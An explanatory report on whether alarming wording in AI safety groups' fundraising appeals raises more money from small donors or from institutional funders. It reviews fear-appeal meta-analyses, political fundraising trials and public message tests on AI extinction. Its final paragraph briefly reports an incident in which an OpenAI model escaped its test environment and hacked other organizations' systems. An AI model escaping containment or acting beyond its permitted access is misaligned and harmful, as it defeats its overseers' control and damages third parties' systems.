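# Alarm in Small-Donor Fundraising Appeals by AI Safety Organizations

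## Who asks whom for money in AI safety

AI safety organizations are groups, mostly nonprofits, that try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing severe harm. They study how AI systems behave, look for ways to make them act as people intend, train new researchers, draft laws and campaign for them. Some also ask the public for money, sometimes warning that AI may kill everyone. Whether the warning helps raise money, and from whom, is a separate question from whether it is true.

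Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field back to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded under another name in 2000. A small circle of private donors paid for the early work. Larger donations followed. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and the foundation Open Philanthropy began a program on AI risk in 2016. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had made about $330 million in grants to the field. Campos and Schiff describe the field as led by elites, unlike the mass movements over climate change or animal welfare. Its members had influence in research laboratories and company boardrooms well before most of the public had heard of them. A growing part of the field took up public campaigning only after ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

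### The organizations that ask

MIRI has moved furthest from research to campaigning. It says it mainly did technical research until about 2022, and has since worked to raise an alarm about the race to superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work (MIRI, 2025). It now argues for an international halt to that race. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a bestselling book on the subject, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

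PauseAI began as a group of volunteers and has operated through a Dutch foundation since February 2024. It organizes protests and pays small stipends and grants to volunteers and local chapters. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate legal entity with its own staff and accounts. It counts more than 50 local groups in 25 states and trains their members to lobby Congress to pause development of the most advanced AI.

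ControlAI concentrates on lawmakers and the media. According to its *About Us* page, its staff have drafted bills for the United Kingdom and the United States, and they make videos and run advertising and advocacy campaigns about the risk of extinction.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, campaigns and makes grants. In 2021 the computer programmer Vitalik Buterin gave it a very large gift, part of which serves as an endowment. FLI's *Finances* page reports that it spent $46.2 million in 2025, of which $26.7 million went to other charitable organizations. FLI has received more than 1,800 donations since its founding, but it did only limited fundraising in 2025 and covered the shortfall from its own funds.

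### Three sources of money

Small donors are people who respond to a public appeal by giving anywhere from a few dollars to tens of thousands. About 50 of the roughly 350 people who gave to MIRI's 2025 appeal gave around $5,000 or more.

Very large donors, such as Buterin, give millions by private arrangement, outside any foundation's grant process. More such donors may come from the AI industry. The seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (2026). They are not obliged to spend it on AI safety, and FLI, for one, refuses donations from AI companies.

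Institutional funders are foundations and funds whose staff or appointed evaluators compare applications and recommend grants. The biggest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, and its staff usually seek out grantees themselves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has organized grants since 2019, mostly with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its part-time evaluators recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025.

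MIRI drew on all three sources within a few months. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) lists $1.8 million from small donors, $1.6 million from SFF, $10 million from Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. The SFF money was a matching grant, so SFF would pay one dollar only for each dollar that other donors gave. The amount this institutional funder paid therefore depended on how small donors responded.

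One person's money can also come through several of these sources. Moskovitz is a main funder of Coefficient Giving, gave to MIRI directly, and in 2026 joined Tallinn as a second funder of SFF's main grant round. The sources differ in who makes the decision. A grant recommended by evaluators depends on their judgment of the applicant, while a private gift may depend only on the donor's own reaction.

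There is no sound estimate of how much AI safety funding comes from small donors and how much from larger funders. The closest is a table of funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a website where people finance AI safety projects. The table's figures for 2025 total about $566 million, including $409 million (72 percent) from Coefficient Giving. Many of the figures are guesses, some grants appear twice, and there is no row for small donors. Manifund also compiles a donation database, Trace, from funders' grant lists, tax filings, some recipients' disclosures and its own estimates. None of these is a count of small gifts to public appeals, and recipients often do not publish one either. Epoch AI's *Support Us* page, for example, names only donations of $70,000 or more.

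The table gives at least a rough sense of scale. MIRI's $1.8 million from small donors equals about 0.3 percent of the $566 million. Even if small donors gave ten times that amount across all organizations, their share would be only about 3 percent. Small donors can therefore matter a great deal to one campaign group while adding very little to the field's total. The July 2026 version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* said that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors.

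### What counts as alarm

Alarm means wording that stresses how severe, likely or near a catastrophe is. These three can vary separately. A writer may warn that everyone would die but put the chance at one percent, or may predict with near certainty that a modest harm will occur next spring.

MIRI's December 2025 appeal includes a line from the book: "The default outcome is lethal, but the situation is not hopeless". "Lethal" conveys severity, and the surrounding passage makes clear that it refers to everyone on Earth. "Default outcome" conveys probability without a number, since it means that death is to be expected if nobody changes course. The line doesn't convey nearness, because it gives no year or span of time.

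Only the words before the comma are alarming. "Not hopeless" is about efficacy, meaning whether a recommended action would work and whether people can carry it out. A reader learns from it that someone can still prevent the catastrophe, but not whether $100 to MIRI would help. MIRI made that connection elsewhere in the appeal by describing its communications and policy teams and the people it hoped to hire. Tests of alarm need to separate threat from efficacy, because if a frightening appeal and a hopeful one differ in both, the result cannot show which difference influenced donors.

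Urgency can also come from a deadline. MIRI's fundraiser closed at midnight on December 31, and later donations would not have counted toward the match. Such a deadline gives people a reason to donate soon, but charities in any field can set one, and it has nothing to do with when superintelligence might arrive.

The writer's sincerity is also separate from how alarming the wording is. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that they were not exaggerating for effect, and MIRI repeated this in the appeal. Readers who believe them may well feel more afraid, but the words "default" and "lethal" would be equally alarming from a writer who privately doubted them.

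Other donation pages give different weight to severity, likelihood and nearness. The headline of PauseAI US's *Donate to help pause AI* page, "Help Us Pause AI Before It's Too Late", is almost entirely about nearness and mentions neither a harm nor its likelihood. *Prevent Artificial Life*, a private individual's fundraiser for AI safety groups, combines all three in the claim that superintelligence "could cause human extinction within the next decade". Center for AI Safety's *Help us mitigate AI risks* page has one sentence on severity, which compares the extinction risk with pandemics and nuclear war, and then describes what donations pay for.

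MIRI also keeps a standing donation page, which describes the institute in one sober sentence about reducing existential risks and then explains how to transfer stock. Alarm is therefore a property of a text, since an organization can make one page more alarming than another without changing its view of the danger.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis being tested is that making an appeal more alarming increases what small donors give, but either doesn't change or reduces what institutional funders give. This assumes that everything else stays the same, including the organization, the project and the sum requested. The hypothesis doesn't cover very large donors, so a gift like Moskovitz's to MIRI is not evidence for or against it.

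Income from a public appeal is the product of three quantities:

income = people reached × share who give × average gift

Alarm could affect how many people see an appeal, what share of them give, or how much they give. A frightening message might spread further in the press and on social media without persuading a larger share of its readers. It might also attract many new people who give very little. Clicks, shares, new supporters and surveys in which people say AI frightens them are therefore not enough to show whether alarm raises more money.

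If the small-donor claim is right, a more alarming version of an appeal should raise more money per reader than a milder version shown to a similar group. If it raises the same or less, that would count against the claim, at least for people who have already opened the message. An organization would then need other evidence, such as wider press coverage that led to donations, to show that alarm raises more money.

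For institutional funders, the corresponding test is whether evaluators rate an otherwise identical proposal lower, or no higher, when its wording is more alarming. Evaluators who gave larger grants because of the alarm would refute the claim. The test is too easy to pass in one respect, because the claim holds even if evaluators ignore tone, though only in its mildest form, that alarm raises no more money. Only a drop in funding caused by the wording would show that alarm puts institutions off. A foundation that declines to pay for a street protest may simply not want to fund protests.

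In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that it could not tell how many funders of its earlier research would also support its new strategy of communications and policy work. It thought this strategy might even be easier to fund, because extinction from AI had received more attention and the case for the strategy was simpler and less technical. Neither reason is the same as alarm. If a message becomes both clearer and more frightening, donors may be responding to the clarity.

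### Why comparing organizations is not enough

Comparing how much organizations raise with the tone of their appeals would not isolate the effect of tone, because the organizations differ in too many other ways. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on AI, asks for support to improve shared understanding of AI, without mentioning catastrophe. It received $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Its tone may have helped, but Coefficient was paying for research, which a protest group does not offer.

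Fame and existing supporters also affect how much a group raises. On the donation platform Every.org, PauseAI US had raised $6,375 from nine supporters toward lobbying software, far less than MIRI raised. Both groups warn of human extinction, but MIRI had a bestselling book and 25 years of contacts, and returning donors provided 62 percent of its small-donor income. *Prevent Artificial Life* had raised $15, probably more because few people saw the page than because of its wording.

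A group's legal or political status can cut it off from institutional money, whatever its tone. Elmore wrote in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that many common charitable funding sources exclude PauseAI US because it is a political organization. ControlAI's American arm is a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit that may lobby freely but whose donors generally cannot deduct their gifts from tax. Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups are very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates founded such a group, so is not a neutral observer. Even if Gates is right, the underfunding is no better evidence that alarm repels foundations than that foundations avoid politics.

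Cause and effect may also run the other way. A group that foundations turn down has to ask the public for money, and may adopt a more alarming tone because it now addresses the public. Belief can produce the same pattern, because people who think extinction is likely tend both to write alarming appeals and to choose campaigning over research.

An organization can avoid these problems by running an experiment in which it randomly assigns readers to receive differently worded appeals. Following one organization through a change of tone is a weaker substitute. MIRI is one such case, but it held no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025, and its work, its fame and public awareness of AI changed over those years along with its message.

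## What charity research shows about fear and giving

A fear appeal describes a threat to persuade people to take a recommended action. Health agencies use fear appeals against smoking and unsafe sex, and political parties and charities use them to raise money. Psychologists have studied them extensively since the 1950s, nearly always by testing whether frightened people change their opinions, plans or habits. Few trials have measured whether fear appeals affect donations.

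### How fear can lead to action or avoidance

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte set out the extended parallel process model to explain why frightening messages only sometimes work. According to the model, a reader judges the threat and then the remedy. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) reviews the model alongside several related theories.

The threat consists of the harm's severity and the reader's susceptibility, or how likely the harm is to strike them. Readers who find the harm trivial or unlikely ignore the message, while those who find it both serious and likely become afraid and want to do something about it.

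The frightened reader then considers whether the recommended action would avert the harm (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, give the example of a tetanus leaflet that described vaccination as the most effective way to prevent the disease, which is a statement about response efficacy. A line about how easy it is to get the vaccine would have addressed self-efficacy.

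Readers who think the remedy is effective and feasible deal with the danger by following the advice, which Witte called danger control. If they think the remedy is useless or impossible, they turn to what Witte called fear control and try to manage their fear instead. They may stop reading, avoid the subject, or decide that the writer is exaggerating. More fear strengthens whichever response the reader has, so the same alarming sentence can lead one person to give and another to deny the danger.

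In an appeal about AI, the details that make the threat convincing can also weaken the case for donating. If the appeal describes rich companies and rival governments racing toward a technology that will kill everyone by default, a small nonprofit seems unlikely to stop them. A leaflet about tetanus doesn't have this problem, because describing the disease as deadly doesn't make the vaccine seem less effective.

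### Whether frightening messages persuade people

Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared a frightening message with a milder message or none at all, and measured attitudes, intentions or behavior. The average effect was d = 0.29 (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. An effect of this size means that the average person who saw the frightening message ended up closer to the recommended position than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

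The results varied across experiments far more than chance would explain. Fear worked better when the message included a statement about efficacy, and when it presented the harm as both severe and likely to affect the reader. It also worked better on audiences with more women, and for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for habits. A monthly pledge is closer to a habit than a single donation is.

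Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, behavior or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired, although opponents often warn that they do. Messages without an efficacy statement had weaker effects, but on average they didn't push people away from the recommended action. This is a milder result than the avoidance one would expect from Witte's model.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested whether more fear works better. Only 21 samples allowed a proper test, which required at least three versions of a message with different amounts of fear. The most frightening version did no better than the moderate one (d = −0.05), though the confidence interval of −0.34 to 0.24 means a modest gain or loss remains possible. This gives a charity that already warns of catastrophe a reason to doubt that stronger wording would add much. Mentioning death did not make appeals especially effective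 either, and none of the three predictions tested about when it should strengthen or weaken a fear appeal held up.

Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had reached a less favorable conclusion in 2013. They objected that earlier reviewers had accepted experiments comparing a frightening message with a mild one when both contained good advice. Such experiments can't show what fear does to people who see no way to avoid the threat. Peters, Ruiter and Kok therefore relied on experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and then measured behavior, and only six qualified. According to Bigsby and Albarracín's summary, fear changed behavior when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), while its overall effect on behavior was 0.11, which could easily be due to chance.

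In an HIV experiment by Smerecnik and Ruiter (2010), the effect of a frightening message depended on the advice that came with it. Some participants read that condoms prevent infection, and others read that infection remains possible even with a condom. The frightening message had a large effect on intentions in the first group (d = 0.76), while the estimate in the second was slightly negative (d = −0.19). Each comparison included only 30 people, so these estimates are rough.

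Both sides agree that fear works better with a credible remedy. They disagree over whether fear without one is merely weak or actually harmful, and over how far to trust experiments that measure only attitudes and intentions. Tannenbaum and colleagues report that their conclusions were the same when they analyzed behavior alone. Six experiments are too few to settle what happens when efficacy is low.

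Bigsby and Albarracín later asked whether fear appeals gain more from saying that the recommended action works or from saying that readers can do it. They combined 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people, leaving out studies that measured only attitudes. Appeals that explicitly linked the action to a good outcome had an effect of 0.35, about twice the 0.18 for appeals that didn't. Telling readers that they were capable of the action made no detectable difference (0.29 with the statement, 0.31 without). The two meta-analyses aren't independent, because Albarracín worked on both and the later one began from the earlier one's list of studies.

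This result suits fundraisers because prospective donors need little reassurance that they can pay by card, but they may doubt that the payment will help.

### From protecting oneself to paying a charity

About 80 percent of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analyzed were about health, and half the samples consisted of people aged 18 to 22, so the participants' responses might not carry over to donors.

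A smoker who quits gets most of the benefit, but someone who gives $100 to prevent human extinction gets no more protection than a neighbor who gives nothing. The gift changes either person's risk by an amount too small to measure. This creates a temptation to let others pay, which economists call free riding. A purely self-interested reader could be terrified of AI, believe that the charity does excellent work, and still reasonably decide not to give. Donors need a motive beyond fear for themselves, such as concern for others, a sense of duty or the satisfaction of taking part.

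The remedy is also less direct than a vaccine, which acts on the recipient's own body. A gift to a campaign group has to pay for staff, who have to persuade lawmakers, who have to pass a law or sign a treaty, which then has to restrain the companies. If each of these four steps had a 50 percent chance of success, all four would succeed about 6 percent of the time. A reader can believe everything an appeal says about the danger and still doubt the proposed response because any of the steps seems implausible.

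There is little direct evidence on fear appeals about shared dangers. In 11 comparisons about the environment or society, with 2,228 people, Bigsby and Albarracín found almost no effect (d = 0.06), compared with 0.55 for cancer. But fear appeals about dental hygiene (0.10) and driving (0.13) also had small effects, even though those dangers are personal. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who included attitudes and had a larger set of studies, found no reliable difference between topics. The low figure for environmental and social topics is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that fear fails whenever a danger is shared.

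In a 1965 experiment from the set that Tannenbaum and colleagues compiled, Powell presented men with a threat to themselves, their families or the nation and measured their attitudes. The threat to the family had a large positive effect (0.84), the threat to the nation had almost none (0.01), and the threat to the listener himself had a negative one (−0.52). Each comparison involved fewer than 30 men, so this is weak evidence at best, but it suggests that a threat to "everyone" may move readers less than a threat to their own children.

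### Experiments that counted donations

*Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism* (Miller and Krosnick, 2004) tested threat in a real fundraising campaign. The researchers worked with NARAL Ohio, an abortion rights group, to mail 9,000 women who were registered Democrats but not members of the group, in parts of the state where it had many members. They randomly assigned each woman one of three letters. Every letter asked for a donation and came with a postcard to President Clinton for her to sign.

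The control letter described the group's aims, its past victories and the difficulty of getting an abortion in Ohio. The threat letter added that powerful members of Congress were working to outlaw one procedure, ban nearly all abortions and stop women in the military from paying for abortions abroad. The opportunity letter instead added that powerful members of Congress were working to remove restrictions, such as waiting periods and limits on insurance coverage.

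About 7,700 letters were delivered. Six women donated after the control letter (0.23 percent), 11 after the threat letter (0.43 percent) and 10 after the opportunity letter (0.39 percent). Miller and Krosnick conclude that threat increases donations and opportunity doesn't, but a difference of one donor between those two letters is too small to support that contrast. Even the gap between threat and control was only marginally significant on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. If the threat and control letters had been equally effective, the threat letter would still have drawn at least 11 of their 17 donors about one time in six.

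The experiment was too small for such a rare response. A researcher would need to deliver about 26,000 copies of each letter to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the response rate from 0.3 to 0.45 percent, and Miller and Krosnick delivered roughly a tenth of that.

Even the control letter opened with a warning that a safe abortion was harder to obtain than at any time since the Supreme Court legalized abortion nationally, so the trial compared an urgent letter with a more specific and more threatening one. The researchers also did not measure fear. They defined threat as the belief that powerful people are trying to change a policy for the worse, and Miller had earlier found that this belief is unrelated to anxiety.

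Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017) report a much larger trial in *The Belief in a Favorable Future*. They believed that people give less when they expect their side to win. On June 30, 2014, the Democratic Governors Association emailed 660,542 people on its fundraising list on behalf of Charlie Crist, the party's candidate for governor of Florida. Half received an email headlined with a poll that showed Democrats narrowly losing to the Republican governor, Rick Scott, and the other half received one with a poll that showed them leading. The emails differed only in the passages about the polls.

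| | "Losing" email | "Leading" email |
|---|---|---|
| Poll, Democrats to Republicans | 41–42 | 44–40 |
| Recipients | 330,240 | 330,302 |
| Opened the email | 12.33% | 12.05% |
| Clicked on the donation link | 0.30% | 0.25% |
| Donors | 196 | 145 |
| Average gift | $22.52 | $20.38 |
| Total raised | $4,413 | $2,954.50 |

The "losing" email brought in 35 percent more donors and 49 percent more money. The two groups were almost the same size, so the extra money came mostly from a larger share of people giving, and partly from larger gifts. The evidence for the difference in donors is strong (p = .006). The evidence for the difference in money is weaker, since a gap at least this large would arise about 8 percent of the time if the wording had no effect.

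This is the best evidence here that a more worrying message can raise more money from the public, but it is hard to attribute the result to fear. Even the "leading" email warned supporters that the party might lose the governorship and put the White House at risk. The emails varied the likelihood of defeat but kept its severity and date the same. Every group's email cited a poll, so it is unclear whether bad news encouraged giving or good news discouraged it. Rogers and colleagues favor complacency as the explanation, and supporters can become less complacent without becoming afraid.

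The polls also differed in how close they were, with the Democrats trailing by one point in one email and leading by four in the other. A supporter might reasonably think that a donation matters more in a one-point race, whichever side is ahead. The "losing" email may therefore have raised efficacy along with threat, the combination that works best in Witte's model.

The "losing" email raised only about $13 per thousand recipients, and the "leading" email about $9. Small donors to MIRI's 2025 appeal gave an average of about $5,000 each. A person deciding whether to give $5,000 probably reads more, compares more charities and thinks for longer than someone who sends $20 after opening a campaign email. The Florida result is therefore informative about quick, small gifts from a large mailing list, but much less so about the donors who matter most to a group like MIRI.

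A larger figure from the same line of research still circulates. *The Motivating Power of Under-Confidence* (Rogers and Moore, 2014) reported that "barely losing" emails raised 55 percent more than "barely winning" ones in two trials with over a million observations. Rogers and Moore later had that working paper removed, so the published Florida trial is the safer source. By then the finding had reached the press, where Nyhan (2014), in *New NYT*, used it to explain why Democrats and Republicans were both telling their supporters that they were close to defeat. Campaigns often use such messages, but this is weak evidence that the messages raise more money, because professional fundraisers copy one another as well as testing their emails.

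NextAfter, a commercial fundraising consultancy, ran a test for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group in Washington. On the last day of a campaign, people who had not yet given received an email about either what they would gain by renewing their membership or what they would lose by letting it lapse. Among 106,066 recipients, 0.78 percent gave after the "loss" email and 0.64 percent after the "gain" email. The difference is statistically convincing, but losing membership benefits is not the kind of danger an extinction appeal describes. Across 25 comparisons from other research on charity messages, whether an appeal emphasized gains or losses made no difference to the likelihood of giving.

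### Guilt and sadness

Charities also use guilt and sadness, which studies often group with fear as negative emotions, although the three arise from different thoughts. People feel fear about harm that may still come, guilt when they believe they have done wrong or failed in a duty, and sadness about a loss, often one that someone else has already suffered. A photograph of a hungry child may make a viewer sad or guilty without causing fear, so its success in raising money is not evidence that fear appeals work.

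*When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combined 26 studies of guilt appeals, with 7,512 participants in total. The average effect was g = 0.19, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.28. (The statistic g is nearly the same as d.) That average combines effects on attitudes, intentions, behavior and how guilty people felt, so it doesn't measure the effect on donations alone. The effect varied with how the message assigned responsibility, whether the cause was something people could control, how close the reader was to the victim and whether the message recommended a way to make amends.

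Making amends relieves guilt in roughly the way efficacy relieves fear, by letting the reader act on the cause of the feeling. But fundraisers can hardly avoid asking for money, and asking outright can spoil the effect. Peng and colleagues cite experiments by Graton and Ric in which people who felt guilty responded well to subtle hints that they could make up for a wrong, while an explicit request, such as one for a donation, could make people feel coerced.

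Most readers of an AI safety appeal have done nothing to cause the danger, so a writer has little basis for appealing to ordinary guilt. A writer could still suggest that readers would fail future generations by doing nothing. This would appeal to what Peng and colleagues call existential guilt, which comes from a sense of social obligation and doesn't require a misdeed. Such an appeal would differ from one that frightens readers for their own lives. Sadness fits extinction even less well, because nobody has yet died in the catastrophe the appeal describes. A charity could write about people AI has already harmed, but it would then be raising money to address a different problem.

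### What else raises donations

Most fundraising techniques increase donations only slightly. Across 21 systematic reviews covering 1,339 studies and more than two million people, the average correlation between using a technique and receiving more money was r = 0.08, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.12. This is equivalent to a d of about 0.16, roughly half the average for fear appeals. The comparison overstates fear's advantage, because most fear studies measured attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than how much people give. Much of the donation research is also limited, because it comes from laboratory games in which people give away a few dollars that the experimenter has just handed them.

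The reviews seldom cover emotional appeals directly and contain no estimate of fear's effect. The closest result is that people give more to causes that seem severe, certain and calamitous, such as a natural disaster, than to milder ones, such as a shortage of school books. This is encouraging for anyone raising money to prevent extinction, but it compares different problems, so it doesn't show whether describing the same problem in more alarming words would raise more money.

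Some of the better-supported techniques are less useful to AI safety groups than others. People give more to a single identified person than to a large group or to victims described only by statistics (r = 0.13), partly because they feel they can make a real difference to one life. Extinction threatens about eight billion people, with no particular victim to identify. A charity could show a photograph of one child, but donors could not save that child without saving everyone else, so they would not feel that they could make a manageable difference.

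Describing what a donation achieves also helps, and AI safety groups can do more of this. A group can report the staff it hired, the lawmakers it met and the bills it drafted, and explain why they matter, even though it can't show that last year's gifts reduced the risk of extinction by any particular amount. Such details also provide response efficacy, which makes fear appeals more persuasive.

People give more when they see others give (r = 0.22) and when others can see them giving (r = 0.15). Any organization can publish a donor list or a running total, whether its appeals are calm or frightening. Tax deductions also appear to increase giving substantially, though the evidence is mainly American and a group's legal status determines whether its donors can claim them.

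The evidence that matching grants increase giving is weaker than their popularity suggests. In laboratory games, promising to match people's gifts increased giving slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance. A genuine match can still be worthwhile because it brings in the matching funder's money even if other donors give no more than they otherwise would.

### When fear is likely to raise donations

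The best-supported condition for a fear appeal to work is that it must explain how the recommended action would reduce the danger. The evidence is mainly from health research, but it is broad, and even critics of fear appeals accept this condition. A charity has to explain how a donation would help, because a reader may agree that extinction is avoidable but expect governments to prevent it. Research on political participation suggests something similar. Cruz Nichols, who studied how Latinos respond to threats over immigration policy, argues that threat alone can immobilize people by making them feel less able to respond, and that campaigners may do better by also presenting a policy that the group can hope to win.

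It probably also helps if the outcome still seems open, though the only evidence for this is the Florida trial, where the Democrats were losing by a single point. MIRI sent a similar message with the words "not hopeless", meaning that we are behind but can still win. But the Democrats could cite a poll to show that the race was close, and there is no equivalent for the risk of extinction. A chance of disaster of 95 percent or more is closer to a lost election, and no trial has tested how donors respond to odds like that.

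Fear may work only on people who already sympathize. NARAL Ohio wrote to Democratic women and the Democratic Governors Association wrote to its own fundraising list, both groups likely to sympathize. In their withdrawn working paper, Rogers and Moore reported that uncommitted voters reacted in the opposite way from supporters, preferring a candidate who was narrowly ahead. If something similar holds for AI, an alarming appeal could raise money from people who already worry about extinction without winning over many others.

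Readers also have to see donating as the right response. The only evidence on this comes from the postcards in the NARAL trial. Women signed and returned 39 of them after the opportunity letter, 28 after the control letter and 23 after the threat letter, although the threat letter had a nominal lead in donations. Miller and Krosnick suggest that people facing a hostile Congress would rather pay for professional lobbyists than send a card to a president whose veto Congress could override. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the idea matters to groups that ask frightened readers both to write to their representatives and to give money, because some readers may only write and feel that they have done their part.

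Fear appeals may lose their effect with repetition. Miller and Krosnick suspected that the women in their trial had already received so many urgent letters that another one had little effect, and they called this threat fatigue. They also suggested that threats might work well for recruiting new donors but poorly for keeping them. They did not test either idea. An experiment by Smart and Fejer (1974), from the set that Tannenbaum and colleagues compiled, offers some indirect support. Warnings about marijuana, a familiar drug, had almost no effect on people's intentions, while warnings about a drug the researchers had made up had a very large effect (d = 1.66). People may be easiest to frighten about things on which they have no opinion yet, and each year more people have an opinion about AI.

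In the Florida trial, however, the extra money from the "losing" email came from people who had given to the party before, not new donors. If that pattern holds elsewhere, alarm would be most useful in appeals to an organization's existing supporters. Such supporters provided most of the small-donor income in MIRI's 2025 fundraiser.

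## How the public responds to warnings of extinction from AI

Researchers have run several experiments on how people react to warnings about AI, but none measured donations to an AI safety organization. Most compare warnings of extinction with warnings of other harms, such as lost jobs, so they test the topic of a message more than how alarming it is. The two are separate, because a warning about job losses can be worded more alarmingly than one about extinction.

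### Extinction compared with other harms

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, which here means AI ending humanity.

The poll used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random. The respondent picked the strongest and the weakest of the four as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. A message picked as strongest and weakest equally often scores about zero.

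Of the six themes, jobs ranked first and children second, while weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Respondents more often picked the other three as weakest, and existential risk had the lowest average. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Each theme had only three messages, so one poor message could greatly lower its average. In the mental health theme, a message about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt reality scored very badly, and without it the theme's average was about zero. Better-written messages about extinction might also have scored higher, but the theme consistently ranked low across groups, which suggests that wording wasn't the only problem.

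A MaxDiff score also only compares the messages with each other, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had helped. The test had no control group, so it can't show whether the extinction messages made people more willing to act than no message at all.

People are not always good judges of what would motivate them, either. *How climate movements can use social media*, from the London School of Economics, describes an example. People told researchers that gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them, but in a field test on 350,000 people, urgent messages worked better, including ones about floods near the reader's home.

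Trippenbach and a co-author work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. A third author works for Blue State, a campaign agency. They have a professional interest in the result, because the paper recommends targeted campaigns about everyday harms, the kind of work that marketers and campaign agencies do. But they regard extinction as a real danger and write that early warnings of it moved them to act.

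In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, ran a larger trial that came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong, summarizes the results. The researchers registered their plans in advance, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, eleven in all, and then measured how willing they were to act. On an index of willingness, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harms to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score.

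The post doesn't explain how Social Change Lab built the index. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers scaled the results to the most effective harm. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of readers were willing to act. Without the underlying figures, it is impossible to tell whether the gap between 100 and 14 reflects a large or small difference in behavior.

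More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence of action than a stated intention, but the figure covers everyone in the trial and doesn't show which harm produced the most signatures. If each person read about one harm, there were roughly 300 readers per harm. With groups of that size, two signing rates near 25 percent would have to differ by about seven percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

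Extinction came last in both studies, but the most effective message differed. Messages about jobs did best in the American test but came well behind those about the environment in the British one, perhaps because Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test any environmental messages in the American study. The countries and methods also differed.

Social Change Lab found that anger, a sense that the harm was happening now, and concern for other people predicted action. Anger was the only emotion that did so, which is discouraging for appeals that rely on fear. But the researchers assigned people to topics, not emotions, so people already inclined to act may have become angry more easily. Leach et al. (2025), in *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media*, found, however, that outrage predicted how widely people shared online petitions but not how many signed them.

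The LessWrong post also cites events outside the laboratory. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against a single data center in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI, since joining a protest takes far more effort than signing a petition.

### Why extinction may leave people unmoved

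Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers. The first is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs, so they may dismiss a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" soon after it catches their attention.

People also underestimate exponential growth. Many warnings about AI assume that AI systems will help build better ones, so that progress keeps speeding up. A reader who expects change at a steady pace will find these warnings unrealistic.

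Their third barrier is a lack of personal reference points. People engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives. A parent can imagine a child becoming dependent on a chatbot, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover, and for many people the closest reference point is a science fiction film.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred these barriers from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the barriers apply to AI. The first is the most doubtful, because Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for similar predictions about mentioning death. The third fits the results better, but it can't explain why messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, since few Americans have personal experience of such weapons.

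In Social Change Lab's trial, reading about AI-enabled warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction itself did, possibly because readers can picture how AI-enabled weapons would kill people. The idea of extinction may be less of an obstacle to concern than the lack of an explanation of how AI would cause it.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the opinion research firm Engagious, supports the same conclusion. The firm held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026, in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July, they heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

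For August, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other organizations' systems. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them, even though the story didn't make the predicted catastrophe any more severe.

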